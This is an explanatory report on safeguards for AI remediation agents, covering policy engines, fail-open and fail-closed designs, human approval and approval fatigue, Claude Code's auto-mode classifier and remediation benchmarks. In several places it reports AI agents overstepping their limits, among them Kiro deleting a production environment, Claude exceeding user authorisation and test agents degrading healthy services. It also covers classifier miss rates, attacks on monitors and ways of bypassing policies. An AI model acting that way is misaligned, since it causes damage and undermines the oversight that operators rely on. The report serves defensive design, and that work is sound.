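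If a limit of six changes an hour resets on the hour, software can make six changes at 10:59 and six more at 11:00. A rolling window prevents this by counting the changes made in the previous 60 minutes. The limit can also fail when two copies of the software request a change at the same moment. If both requests are checked against a count of five, both go ahead and the total reaches seven. To prevent this, the engine has to check the count and reserve a place in a single step, which Microsoft's draft requires for its limit on simultaneous executions.

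If a policy limits automated changes to a percentage of the fleet, it can block every change in a small fleet. With eight servers, changing one affects 12.5% of the fleet, so a 10% limit would block all changes. A limit of "10% or one server, whichever is larger" would avoid this.

The two limits can also interfere with each other. Restoring a model on 200 servers, 20 at a time, takes ten batches. If each batch takes five minutes and counts as a change, the software reaches its limit of six after half an hour, with 120 servers restored and 80 still running the faulty version. It then has to wait another half-hour for the earliest batch to drop out of the window. This is a bad place to stop, because Knight Capital's losses began with servers running different versions. The operator can count the whole rollback as one change, or make the software check beforehand that it has enough changes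 left for all ten batches. Emergency stops should have a separate limit. Otherwise, six failed repairs could use up the allowed changes and leave the software unable to disable the tool causing the harm.

### Testing a change to the rules

A policy is a text file, so operators can keep every version, review edits and return to an earlier version, as they can with any other code. Microsoft supplies a check for the structure of policy files before they enter a repository. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes a framework for testing what the rules decide. The three requests above would make good tests to rerun after every edit.

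Past incidents supply harder cases for testing a policy. Open Policy Agent can log each decision with its inputs and details of the policy bundle in use. Its *Decision Logs* documentation explains that the log can also hold values that would differ on a second run, so that engineers can replay the decision later. Styra's *log-replay* reruns past decisions under a changed policy and lists those that would change. In an example from CapFence Labs, a small project, the old policy requires approval for payments above $1,000, and the new one denies payments above $2,500. Replaying a $5,000 payment shows the decision changing from requiring approval to denial.

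Suppose an operator replays 400 logged requests from past incidents against a proposed rule. The rule blocks nine of the 12 requests that made matters worse, but also 30 of the 388 useful ones. Replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, because it doesn't run the model again.

Partly for that reason, operators also try new rules on live traffic. In AgentCore's observation mode, according to AWS, the engine evaluates a new rule on every request and logs the result, but only the established rules affect the decision. The operator can then see which working repairs the new rule would have blocked. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends the same precaution for a whole engine before it enforces anything. Observation is a weak test of rules for rare events, since a rule for severe alarms goes untested if none occur during a two-week trial. If someone forgets to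 switch the engine to enforcement, it logs its decisions but blocks nothing. The troubleshooting list in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* includes this mistake.

Automated reasoning can cover requests that nobody has logged or thought of. AWS's Cedar Analysis turns rules into mathematical formulas and looks for requests that would satisfy them. This is feasible because Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and Platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the tool reports that the rule can never apply. (The author meant "or".)

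The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS describes a policy that permits bulk discounts except on limited editions. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, although the added condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old version refused, now gets the discount.

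A proof of this kind shows what the rules do, but not whether they match what the administrator intended. AgentCore can have a language model translate plain English into Cedar and then run the analysis on the result. If an administrator asks for refunds "up to $1,000", a rule that stops at $999.99 is as consistent as one that includes $1,000. The check may also flag a deliberate rule. AWS's tool flags any prohibition that cancels out a permission, and AgentCore rejects policies with such findings by default. An emergency ban on all refunds cancels a permission on purpose, so operators should find out in advance whether the checker will block it.

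### Sequences, false facts and stale rules

Rules that are each sensible can together permit a harmful sequence of actions. Suppose a looser policy than the one above lets software delete any index that is not in use. An agent redirects the chatbot to yesterday's snapshot, which the policy permits. The original index is now out of use, so the policy permits its deletion as well, and the investigators lose their evidence. A rule against deleting any index that was in use within the past 30 days would prevent this, but the policy's writers would have to foresee the problem. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* cites the order of steps as one reason for its new language.

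A sound rule can still produce the wrong decision if it is given false facts. The example policy allows the remediation agent to disable a tool when an alarm is severe. If the agent rates the alarm itself, it could disable the tool after mistaking a minor fault for a severe one. In an AWS example about discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. A rule that requires at least 50 units will reject a stated quantity of 10, but it can't detect that the model wrote 50 when the customer wanted 10. Microsoft warns that an agent could tamper with the report of its circumstances if it runs in the same process as the software that produces the report, and suggests running the policy engine separately or signing the facts.

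Rules also go out of date. Cedar's documentation gives the example of an employee, Jane, who leaves a company. If a newcomer later receives the user name "jane", every permission that mentions the name applies to the newcomer. The company can prevent this by using identifiers that it never reuses. A label such as "previous-model" has the same problem, because it refers to a different model after each release. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the consultancy Rubinlake expects most teams to find it harder to decide who owns the policy files than to run Microsoft's engine.

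When two rules conflict, the engine needs a method for choosing between them, and Microsoft's draft offers four. For example, a rule with priority 50 might allow one agent to read files, while a company-wide rule with priority 10 blocks everything. If denials always override, the engine refuses the read. Under Microsoft's default, the rule with the higher priority wins, so the engine allows it. The draft stops a team's policy file from overriding a company-wide denial by reusing the denial's name. However, a team can set its file to inherit no rules from above, which removes the company's denials. Anyone who can edit a team's file may therefore be able to bypass the company's policy.

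### When the check is stale or unavailable

Policy engines keep copies of data because looking up every fact for each decision takes time. Open Policy Agent holds its policies and much of its data in memory. If it refreshes the data on the hour and the operator withdraws a permission at 10:05, the permission may keep working for another 55 minutes. Fetching the data during each decision avoids this delay but makes the engine slower and dependent on another service. Some systems check an agent only at startup and reuse that decision, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns against.

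Copies do, however, let the engine keep working if its central server fails. If the engine is down, the enforcement point must either allow the action (fail-open) or refuse it (fail-closed). An engine that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. The outage that calls for a repair may well have taken down the engine too, so the share of repairs affected could be higher than the one in a thousand expected if the engine's failures were unrelated to other faults.

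Failing closed suits a database restore, because a wrong restore can wipe out a day's orders and waiting for the engine or a person usually does less harm. Failing open is most justified when the action is disabling a tool that is paying out money by mistake. If the enforcement point refuses to disable the tool because the engine is down, the losses continue, and the operator can always switch the tool back on. It makes sense to store a short list of such stops in the enforcement point and refuse everything else during an outage. An attacker who knocked out the engine could then at worst get some tools switched off. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an add-on that connects Microsoft's toolkit to another agent framework, lets the operator choose whether an error stops the program, allows the action or denies the action.

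Microsoft's draft tells developers never to fail open, because attackers can exploit a system that allows actions on error. But it also tells the engine to skip an outside engine that reports an error, and to apply the default action if no other outside engine answers. That default is "allow" unless the operator has changed it, so a fault in an outside engine such as Open Policy Agent could let an action through. Elsewhere, the draft requires a denial when communication with an outside engine fails. Operators can avoid this contradiction by setting the default to "deny", which blocks the action in both cases.

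When a single rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides as if the rule did not exist. Its designers considered denying the whole request instead, but feared that an application with 100 working rules would refuse everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Skipping a faulty permission is fail-closed, since Cedar then refuses more than it should, but skipping a faulty prohibition makes it allow more than it should. For example, a rule might forbid restoring a model whose data format differs from the current one. If a request omits the format, the rule produces an error, Cedar skips it, and any general permission to restore models takes effect. Cedar reports the error with its answer, so the enforcement point can refuse whenever a prohibition has failed. AgentCore also checks rules in advance against a description of each tool's inputs, which catches many such errors.

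### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Despite these gaps, fixed rules have an advantage over asking a model whether a repair looks safe. A model may answer differently when someone rewords the request, or when a log file contains an attacker's instructions. Cedar gives the same answer to the same request every time, and AWS used automated reasoning to prove that it refuses requests by default. An auditor can see which rule decided a request and which facts the engine received, and can rerun the decision a year later.

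This predictability covers only the step from facts to decision, and some of the facts may come from a model. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows an AgentCore rule that compares a classifier's score, between 0 and 1, with a threshold. The comparison is fixed and auditable, but the score is a model's judgement and may change with the wording of the request. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule blocks a request that scores 0.81, but the same request in slightly different words may score 0.79 and pass.

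Checking a repair against the rules also doesn't show whether it will help. If the double refunds came from a fault in the order database, the example policy would still let the software disable the refund tool. It would also let an agent that misdiagnosed the problem disable the wrong tool in every severe alarm, up to six times an hour, and the log would show that each decision followed the rules.

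## When must a person approve, and does approval work?

A policy engine lets a remediation agent disable the wrong tool if the rules permit it. A person who reviews the request first may spot the misdiagnosis, but people often approve requests without noticing a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine approval prompts. It therefore makes sense to ask for approval rarely, and mainly for actions that would be hard to undo.

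### Five levels of approval

| Level | What the software does | Which actions it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Acts at once and tells a person afterwards | Easy to reverse, with a small blast radius | Restart one of eight servers |
| Act unless someone objects | Announces the action, waits a few minutes, then acts | Reversible with some effort, and fairly urgent | Return all traffic to last week's model |
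| Wait for one person | Does nothing until someone approves | Hard to reverse, or with a large blast radius | Restore a customer database from a snapshot |
| Wait for two people | Does nothing until two people approve separately | Irreversible, with a large blast radius | Delete and rebuild a production environment |
| Never act | Refuses, whoever approves | Too dangerous for software to do at all | Change its own permissions |

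The same action can require a stricter level of approval when its blast radius is larger. Restarting one server out of eight barely affects customers, but restarting all eight at once takes the service offline, so a person should approve it.

Urgency justifies a looser level of approval only for reversible actions, such as disabling a tool that is paying refunds twice. If a disk is nearly full and the quickest fix is to delete old records, the software should look for a reversible alternative, such as moving them elsewhere, and leave the deletion to a person.

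A chance to object offers protection only if someone is reading the announcements. At three in the morning, a five-minute notice may offer no more protection than acting immediately and reporting the action, while delaying it by five minutes.

A second approver helps only if the two decide separately. If each would catch 60% of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second person sees the first approval and trusts it, the two still catch only 60%.

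### What an approval request must show

Microsoft's *Run Modes* includes a sample approval request from Azure SRE Agent, a remediation agent for systems on Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The agent reports that a production application is slow because of high memory usage. It proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers Approve and Deny buttons.

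The approver can see what will happen and to which application, but not how the agent found the cause, how many customers would notice or what will happen if nobody approves. A fuller request might look like this:

```
ACTION       Restart app-service-prod
EVIDENCE     Memory at 96% for 12 minutes, rising since the 13:20 release
EFFECT       No service for 30 to 60 seconds, about 400 users connected
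WAY BACK     None needed, no data or settings change
IF REFUSED   Replies stay slow, memory runs out at about 14:30
CHECK AFTER  Memory below 70% ten minutes after the restart
EXPIRES      14:15, or earlier if anyone changes the application
```

AWS says its equivalent product, AWS DevOps Agent, writes mitigation plans that include steps to check that a repair worked and revert it if necessary.

The first line of an approval request should come from the enforcement point, which has the exact command, not from the agent's description of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier checking the coding agent's actions doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. A hurried engineer who reads "safe cleanup of unused files" could be misled in the same way.

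An approval can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer approves the restart of an idle server at 14:02, but the software doesn't act until 14:20, when that server is carrying all the traffic. To prevent this, the small software vendor DocuWriter lets an approval lapse if the target or the user's permissions have changed since the request, according to its documentation, *Agent actions and approvals*. The user then has to ask for a new proposal.

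Approvals can also differ in scope. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of buttons an operator might see. A broader approval reduces later prompts, but it may cover actions the approver has not reviewed.

### When nobody answers

An approval gate needs a time limit and a default action if no one answers. Suppose an agent asks at 03:00 to restore a database. The software pages the engineer on call, pages a second engineer after five minutes and refuses the restore after ten. If each engineer answers in time on 80% of occasions, independently of the other, someone answers 96% of the time. While it waits, the software can take a smaller step that needs no approval, such as making the database read-only. It should never treat a timeout as approval for an irreversible action, because a faulty agent could then carry out that action at night when no one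 answers.

Azure SRE Agent can start child agents, which cannot pause to wait for a user to approve a command. If a check on a child agent's command returns "ask", the software blocks the command before it runs, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*.

Engineers also need an emergency override, because the rules may forbid the right repair or require approval from someone who can't be reached. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes two such overrides for Azure SRE Agent. An on-call engineer can add a rule that lets the agent use a tool without approval in a single conversation, but it can't override a global prohibition. An administrator can override even a global prohibition with a hook, which is a script or model that checks each tool call before it runs. The system logs every such override.

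An override should record who used it, cover one action and expire soon afterwards. It should also alert a colleague, and somebody should review it the next day. If engineers need the same override every week, the operator should probably change the rule it bypasses.

### Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent

Azure SRE Agent has two modes. In Review mode, it proposes a change to the customer's cloud resources and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Commands that only read information run without approval in either mode.

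A new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode, and the plan's setting takes precedence. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but customers have to select it for each plan. As recently as October 2025, Microsoft promised that, by default, the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval.

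Review mode covers only infrastructure. The agent can send emails and post messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, without approval, even though these actions are among the hardest to undo.

Customers can add "ask" rules for individual tools, but these rules don't guarantee human approval either. In Autonomous mode, the software approves the requests itself. An "allow" rule overrides an "ask" rule, and any user can add an "allow" rule to a conversation, even though only administrators can press Approve. A customer who needs a limit that ordinary users can't loosen has to use a global prohibition.

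Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the types they always approve to Autonomous. That is a reasonable start, but a few weeks may not provide much evidence. If 20 approved repairs all went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Customers may also always approve a type of proposal out of habit, whether or not the proposals are sound.

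AWS originally advised customers to give AWS DevOps Agent read-only access, so that it could investigate faults and suggest repairs but not carry them out. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks for, on 25 August 2026. Actions that create or modify resources are off until the customer enables them, and AWS's activity log records who approved each one.

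Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature and quoted AWS's rules for it. Each change needs its own approval, after which the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation on the approved resources. Even with an operator's approval, the agent refuses to delete resources or loosen the limits on its own permissions. Operators have to delete resources with their own credentials.

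Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. In the first test, a firewall rule was missing. The agent correctly planned to add it back but couldn't, because the operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama pressed Approve. The narrow list prevents some damage, but it also leaves some correct repairs, such as adding back the firewall rule, to people.

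### Do people read what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. Anthropic's experiment is relevant to both, but it can't fully separate them.

A research vendor recruited testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

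Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have trusted the agent, while others may not have understood the command or may not have cared because the project wasn't theirs. To isolate automation bias, the study would have needed a second group that judged the same commands without an AI agent proposing them. The fall may also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

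In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They probably read plans more closely, since plans come up less often and describe something they have an opinion about. But they may also reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they notice danger. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

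The number of approval requests limits how carefully anyone can read them. If one person handles 300 requests in an eight-hour shift without breaks, each request gets 96 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, 300 requests take 25 hours, or just over three shifts.

Requests also don't arrive evenly. Suppose the reviewer spends exactly 80 seconds on each one. If the 300 requests arrive at random, a request waits 200 seconds on average before the reviewer opens it. If an incident produces 30 requests in ten minutes, the last one waits almost half an hour. The operator can reduce the reviewer's load by letting software carry out the easily reversible requests and report what it did. If those make up 240 of the 300, the reviewer can spend eight minutes on each of the other 60.

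### Claude Code's auto mode

In response, Anthropic replaced most of the approval prompts with a classifier. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026.

Reading files and editing them inside the user's project need no check, because the user can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about whatever it flagged. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions.

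Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts the number wrongly blocked from 85 to four, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to remediation and also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

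In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A remediation agent could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "fix the outage", which doesn't authorise it to delete a database.

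Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the tester experiment, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had blocked. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, though more attentive reviewers might add more.

Outside the experiment, the evidence is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

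When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would take about 5,000 actions to collect 20 blocks. Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be unrelated false alarms. Either the agent is repeatedly attempting actions that are off limits or the classifier is misclassifying actions the task requires, and a person has to work out which.

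Anthropic also uses auto mode internally. It reports that the classifier stopped Claude from ending processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together) and from deleting model-training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Even so, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which include many of the repairs a remediation agent would make. It concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

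### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, customers in one AWS region lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. The newspaper cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter and said the outage lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS engineers had reportedly let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

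Amazon blamed user error and a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports a spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Gizmodo replied that an AI agent had made this error, even though a person could have made it too.

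Both accounts could be true, since Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and the role could have wrongly allowed it. In its statement, Amazon disputes the cause but doesn't deny the deletion. But the two accounts call for different remedies.

If Kiro's choice was the main problem, an approval gate might have prevented the deletion, because an engineer who read a request to delete a production environment would have an obvious reason to refuse. But Kiro asks for approval by default, so either somebody approved the deletion, in which case approval failed, or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask. Neither side has publicly said which.

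If the role was the main problem, approval would have been a poor safeguard. An engineer who believed that the role couldn't affect production might have assumed the deletion would only remove a test copy and approved it. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if someone had approved it by mistake. AWS DevOps Agent's block on deleting resources works this way.

Afterwards Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. If a colleague reviews the access rather than each command, reviews happen less often and may get more attention, but the colleague has to decide before knowing what the agent will do.

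### Which actions gain most from review

Let q be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, r the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches and L the loss from a harmful one. On average, review prevents a loss of

q × r × L

and is worthwhile if this exceeds the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time. (The formula leaves out good repairs that the reviewer refuses by mistake.)

Suppose an agent proposes to restore a database, with a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost $500,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes prevents an average loss of $15,000, so the review is worthwhile if waiting ten minutes for it costs $10,000. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, prevents an average loss of $3,400, which is less than the delay costs. If the agent instead proposes to disable a tool, with the same 5% chance of a mistake that might cost $2,000, even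 the better reviewer prevents an average loss of only $60.

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have information the software lacks. An agent may mistake a surge of orders for an attack when the shop's staff know that a sale started at noon. According to IT Brew, the consultant CJ Combs added a confirmation step to a client's scheduling agent for this reason. The agent might invite the wrong person to a meeting, so it shows the sales staff the proposed schedule before booking anything. They would probably spot a wrong name at once, but would struggle to judge whether to approve a database command.

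Approval also makes a named person answerable for the decision. This may encourage care and gives investigators someone to question. But if that person had only 96 seconds and no evidence beyond the agent's own summary, the approval record is mostly useful for assigning blame.

Operators can measure r for their own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting dangerous requests that can't run and counting how many the reviewers refuse. If reviewers refuse only three out of 20, the operator should send them fewer requests or tighten the agent's permissions, since a second reviewer with the same habits would still let most bad requests through.

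## How safely do AI agents carry out repairs in tests?

Whether human review is worthwhile depends partly on how often an agent proposes something harmful. Researchers estimate this by deliberately breaking a test system and letting an agent repair it. In one such test, a language model that acted without any check degraded about a quarter of the previously healthy services. Added safeguards cut this to about one in twenty, but sent more than a third of the proposed actions to people. The test systems are small and the tests cover few faults, so the results are better evidence of which safeguards help than of how often an agent would do harm in production.

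### How a test works

AIOpsLab is a benchmark for AI agents that operate cloud systems. It runs three applications on Kubernetes, a common platform for running programs across many servers. Each consists of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. The test software introduces a fault, such as a wrong port number, a crashed program or a revoked database permission. The agent receives logs, measurements and tools for running commands, and the software scores the result.

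*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 86 AIOpsLab tasks. The agent must determine whether anything is wrong in 32 of them, locate the fault in 28, identify its cause in 13 and make a repair in only 13. An agent can therefore get a high overall score while repairing very little.

Even a score for repairs alone can hide harm. Suppose one agent fixes 80 of 100 faults and leaves the other 20 unchanged. A second agent fixes 85 but deletes customer data in five of the remaining cases. The second has the higher success rate, though few operators would prefer it. An agent may also restart two healthy services before it finds the faulty one, and a check of whether the system is healthy at the end will not detect those unnecessary restarts.

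A useful test records every change the agent made, how many healthy services got worse, how long recovery took and whether failed repairs could be reversed. It should also count handovers to people, because an agent could avoid doing harm by handing over every incident without repairing anything.

### STRATUS: undo whatever makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A detection agent notices the fault, and a diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause. Both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans the repair and runs the commands, and an undo agent reverses them if the repair fails. A conventional program decides which agent runs next.

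STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

µ = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent records the score, runs a plan of at most 20 commands and measures the score again. STRATUS keeps the changes if the score is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them all.

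In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a bad software image and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS returns the system to its earlier state, with severity at 15.

The rule is enough to prove that, between plans, severity never exceeds its level when the incident began. Reading the system's state doesn't change severity, STRATUS keeps a plan only if severity ends no higher than it started, and undoing a plan restores the earlier severity. But severity can rise during a plan, while customers are still using the system. In the second example, they would have experienced a severity of 30.

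A repair can also cause harm that the score doesn't count. Suppose a disk is full and the agent removes old orders from it. STRATUS replaces deletions with moves to a backup volume, so the data would survive. But the alert would clear, the score would fall, and STRATUS would keep the change even though customers could no longer see those orders.

STRATUS records each change the agent makes on a stack, along with the earlier state of the affected object. To undo a plan, the undo agent reverses these changes, starting with the latest. This suits Kubernetes because operators declare the state they want and the platform works towards it, so restoring an old setting mostly means declaring the old state again. STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo.

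The proof assumes that undo is exact and that only one agent makes changes at a time. Chen and colleagues concede that exact undo remains difficult when a change affects an application's internal state or an outside system. The lock covers only STRATUS's own agents, so if an engineer edits a setting while a plan is running, an undo could overwrite that edit.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes undoing changes when several writers act at once as an open research problem. One agent's task may edit files, insert database records and call a web service, and some of these systems keep no earlier versions. The paper proposes tagging every change with the identifier of the task that made it, so that software can reverse one task's changes without touching another's. It does not settle how much of a long task to undo, or when to let the agent repair a half-finished change instead.

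According to Chen and colleagues, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks. They attribute much of this improvement to undo, which lets the agent try again from a known state. The ratio alone is weak evidence of reliability, because success rates rising from 10% to 15% and from 60% to 90% are both 1.5-fold increases.

### AOI: the planner cannot touch the system

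Yang and colleagues argue that STRATUS ties reasoning too closely to execution, so it attempts repairs before it has enough evidence and damages the system further. The criticism applies mainly to STRATUS's mitigation agent, which both plans and acts, because the detection and diagnosis agents are read-only.

In AOI, an agent called the Observer decides what to do next but can't run any command. It can send a Probe, which only reads, or an Executor, which makes changes using commands that match one of 47 permitted patterns. The Executor can order one more reading before it acts. A fourth agent summarizes the output of both, and the Observer receives only the summary. If the summary omits an important log line, the Observer will plan without it.

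When a command fails, AOI's Executor analyses the error and writes a corrected command. STRATUS would restore the earlier state if the failure had raised severity. The two designs could be combined, using AOI's separation to reduce bad attempts and STRATUS's stack to reverse those that still happen.

| Model | System | Repairs completed, out of 13 | Causes identified, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
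| GPT-4o-mini | Benchmark's reference agent | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | STRATUS | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AOI | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Benchmark's reference agent | 10 | 2 |

AOI completed four more repairs than STRATUS with the same model, but this is weak evidence that AOI is better because each system tried each task only once. The plain reference agent beat both when it used a stronger model. Even that model is now more than a year old, so the absolute numbers are out of date.

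Claude completed most repairs but, in separate diagnosis tasks, rarely identified the cause. A restart or a rollback to the previous version can work without a diagnosis, as Chen and colleagues point out, but the fault may then come back. The comparison also counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often STRATUS caused the damage that Yang and colleagues describe, or whether Claude broke anything while making its ten repairs.

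With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3% of all 86 tasks in at least one of five runs, but only 38.6% in an average run. The higher figure is a suitable measure for answering questions, where a wrong answer does little harm, but in production each failed repair changes a live system before the next attempt begins.

In each run, AOI completed three of the 13 repairs. The paper interprets this consistency as a sign that failures reflect fixed limits of ability rather than chance. But AOI completed six different repairs at least once, so the set of successful repairs must have changed between runs, and an operator could not have relied on it to repeat a repair it had completed before.

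### GuardedAct: try the repair on a replica

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardedAct, which tries each proposed repair on a simplified replica before it reaches the real system. The language model can choose from only five types of action. The replica consists of stand-in programs connected like the real services. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and simulates the next 60 seconds.

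GuardedAct then estimates the blast radius of an action a:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers services within three steps of the target. The weight w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated minute during which the service is markedly slower or produces more errors. If an action degrades a service of weight 0.8 for half the minute and one of weight 0.2 for the whole minute, B is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

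The next formula gives confidence in being able to reverse the action:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a))

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for the incident, and r(a) is a fixed reversibility score for that type of action. GuardedAct acts if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Action | Reversibility score | Runs without review if its blast radius is |
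|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any size |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | At most 73% of the largest |
| Move traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | At most 57% of the largest |
| Drain a service (stop sending it work) | 0.20 | At most 50% of the largest |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | At most 44% of the largest |

The gate therefore never stops a configuration rollback, however much damage the replica predicts. A rollback can spread a fault, as Knight Capital's did.

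The gate also compares candidates only with one another. A restart with a blast radius of 0.6 needs review if the largest radius among the candidates is 1.0, because its RC is then 0.46. If the model adds a candidate with a radius of 1.5, the restart's RC rises to 0.64 and it runs without review. An absolute limit on blast radius would prevent this.

Cai and colleagues injected five faults into a test social network of 30 pods, with 100 trials for each fault.

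| Measure | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Model limited to five actions | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Failed repairs reversed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

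A runbook is a written procedure for each type of fault. Damage fell by 20.4 points in total. Limiting the model to five actions accounts for 11.4 of those points and needs no replica. The replica and the gate account for the other 9, but they add about eight seconds to each action and lead to many more requests for approval.

The paper doesn't describe who reviewed those requests or how long the reviews took. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, which leaves little time for a person to read a request. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reports a similarly short time for a security agent that changes nothing without human approval, with a median of 6.3 seconds from detection through approval. Such figures probably understate how long a careful review would take.

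Loosening the gate from 0.6 to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with about 12% harm, and 5% of actions went to people. Tightening it to 0.9 cut harm to below 2%, but only 65% of trials recovered and 80% of actions went to people.

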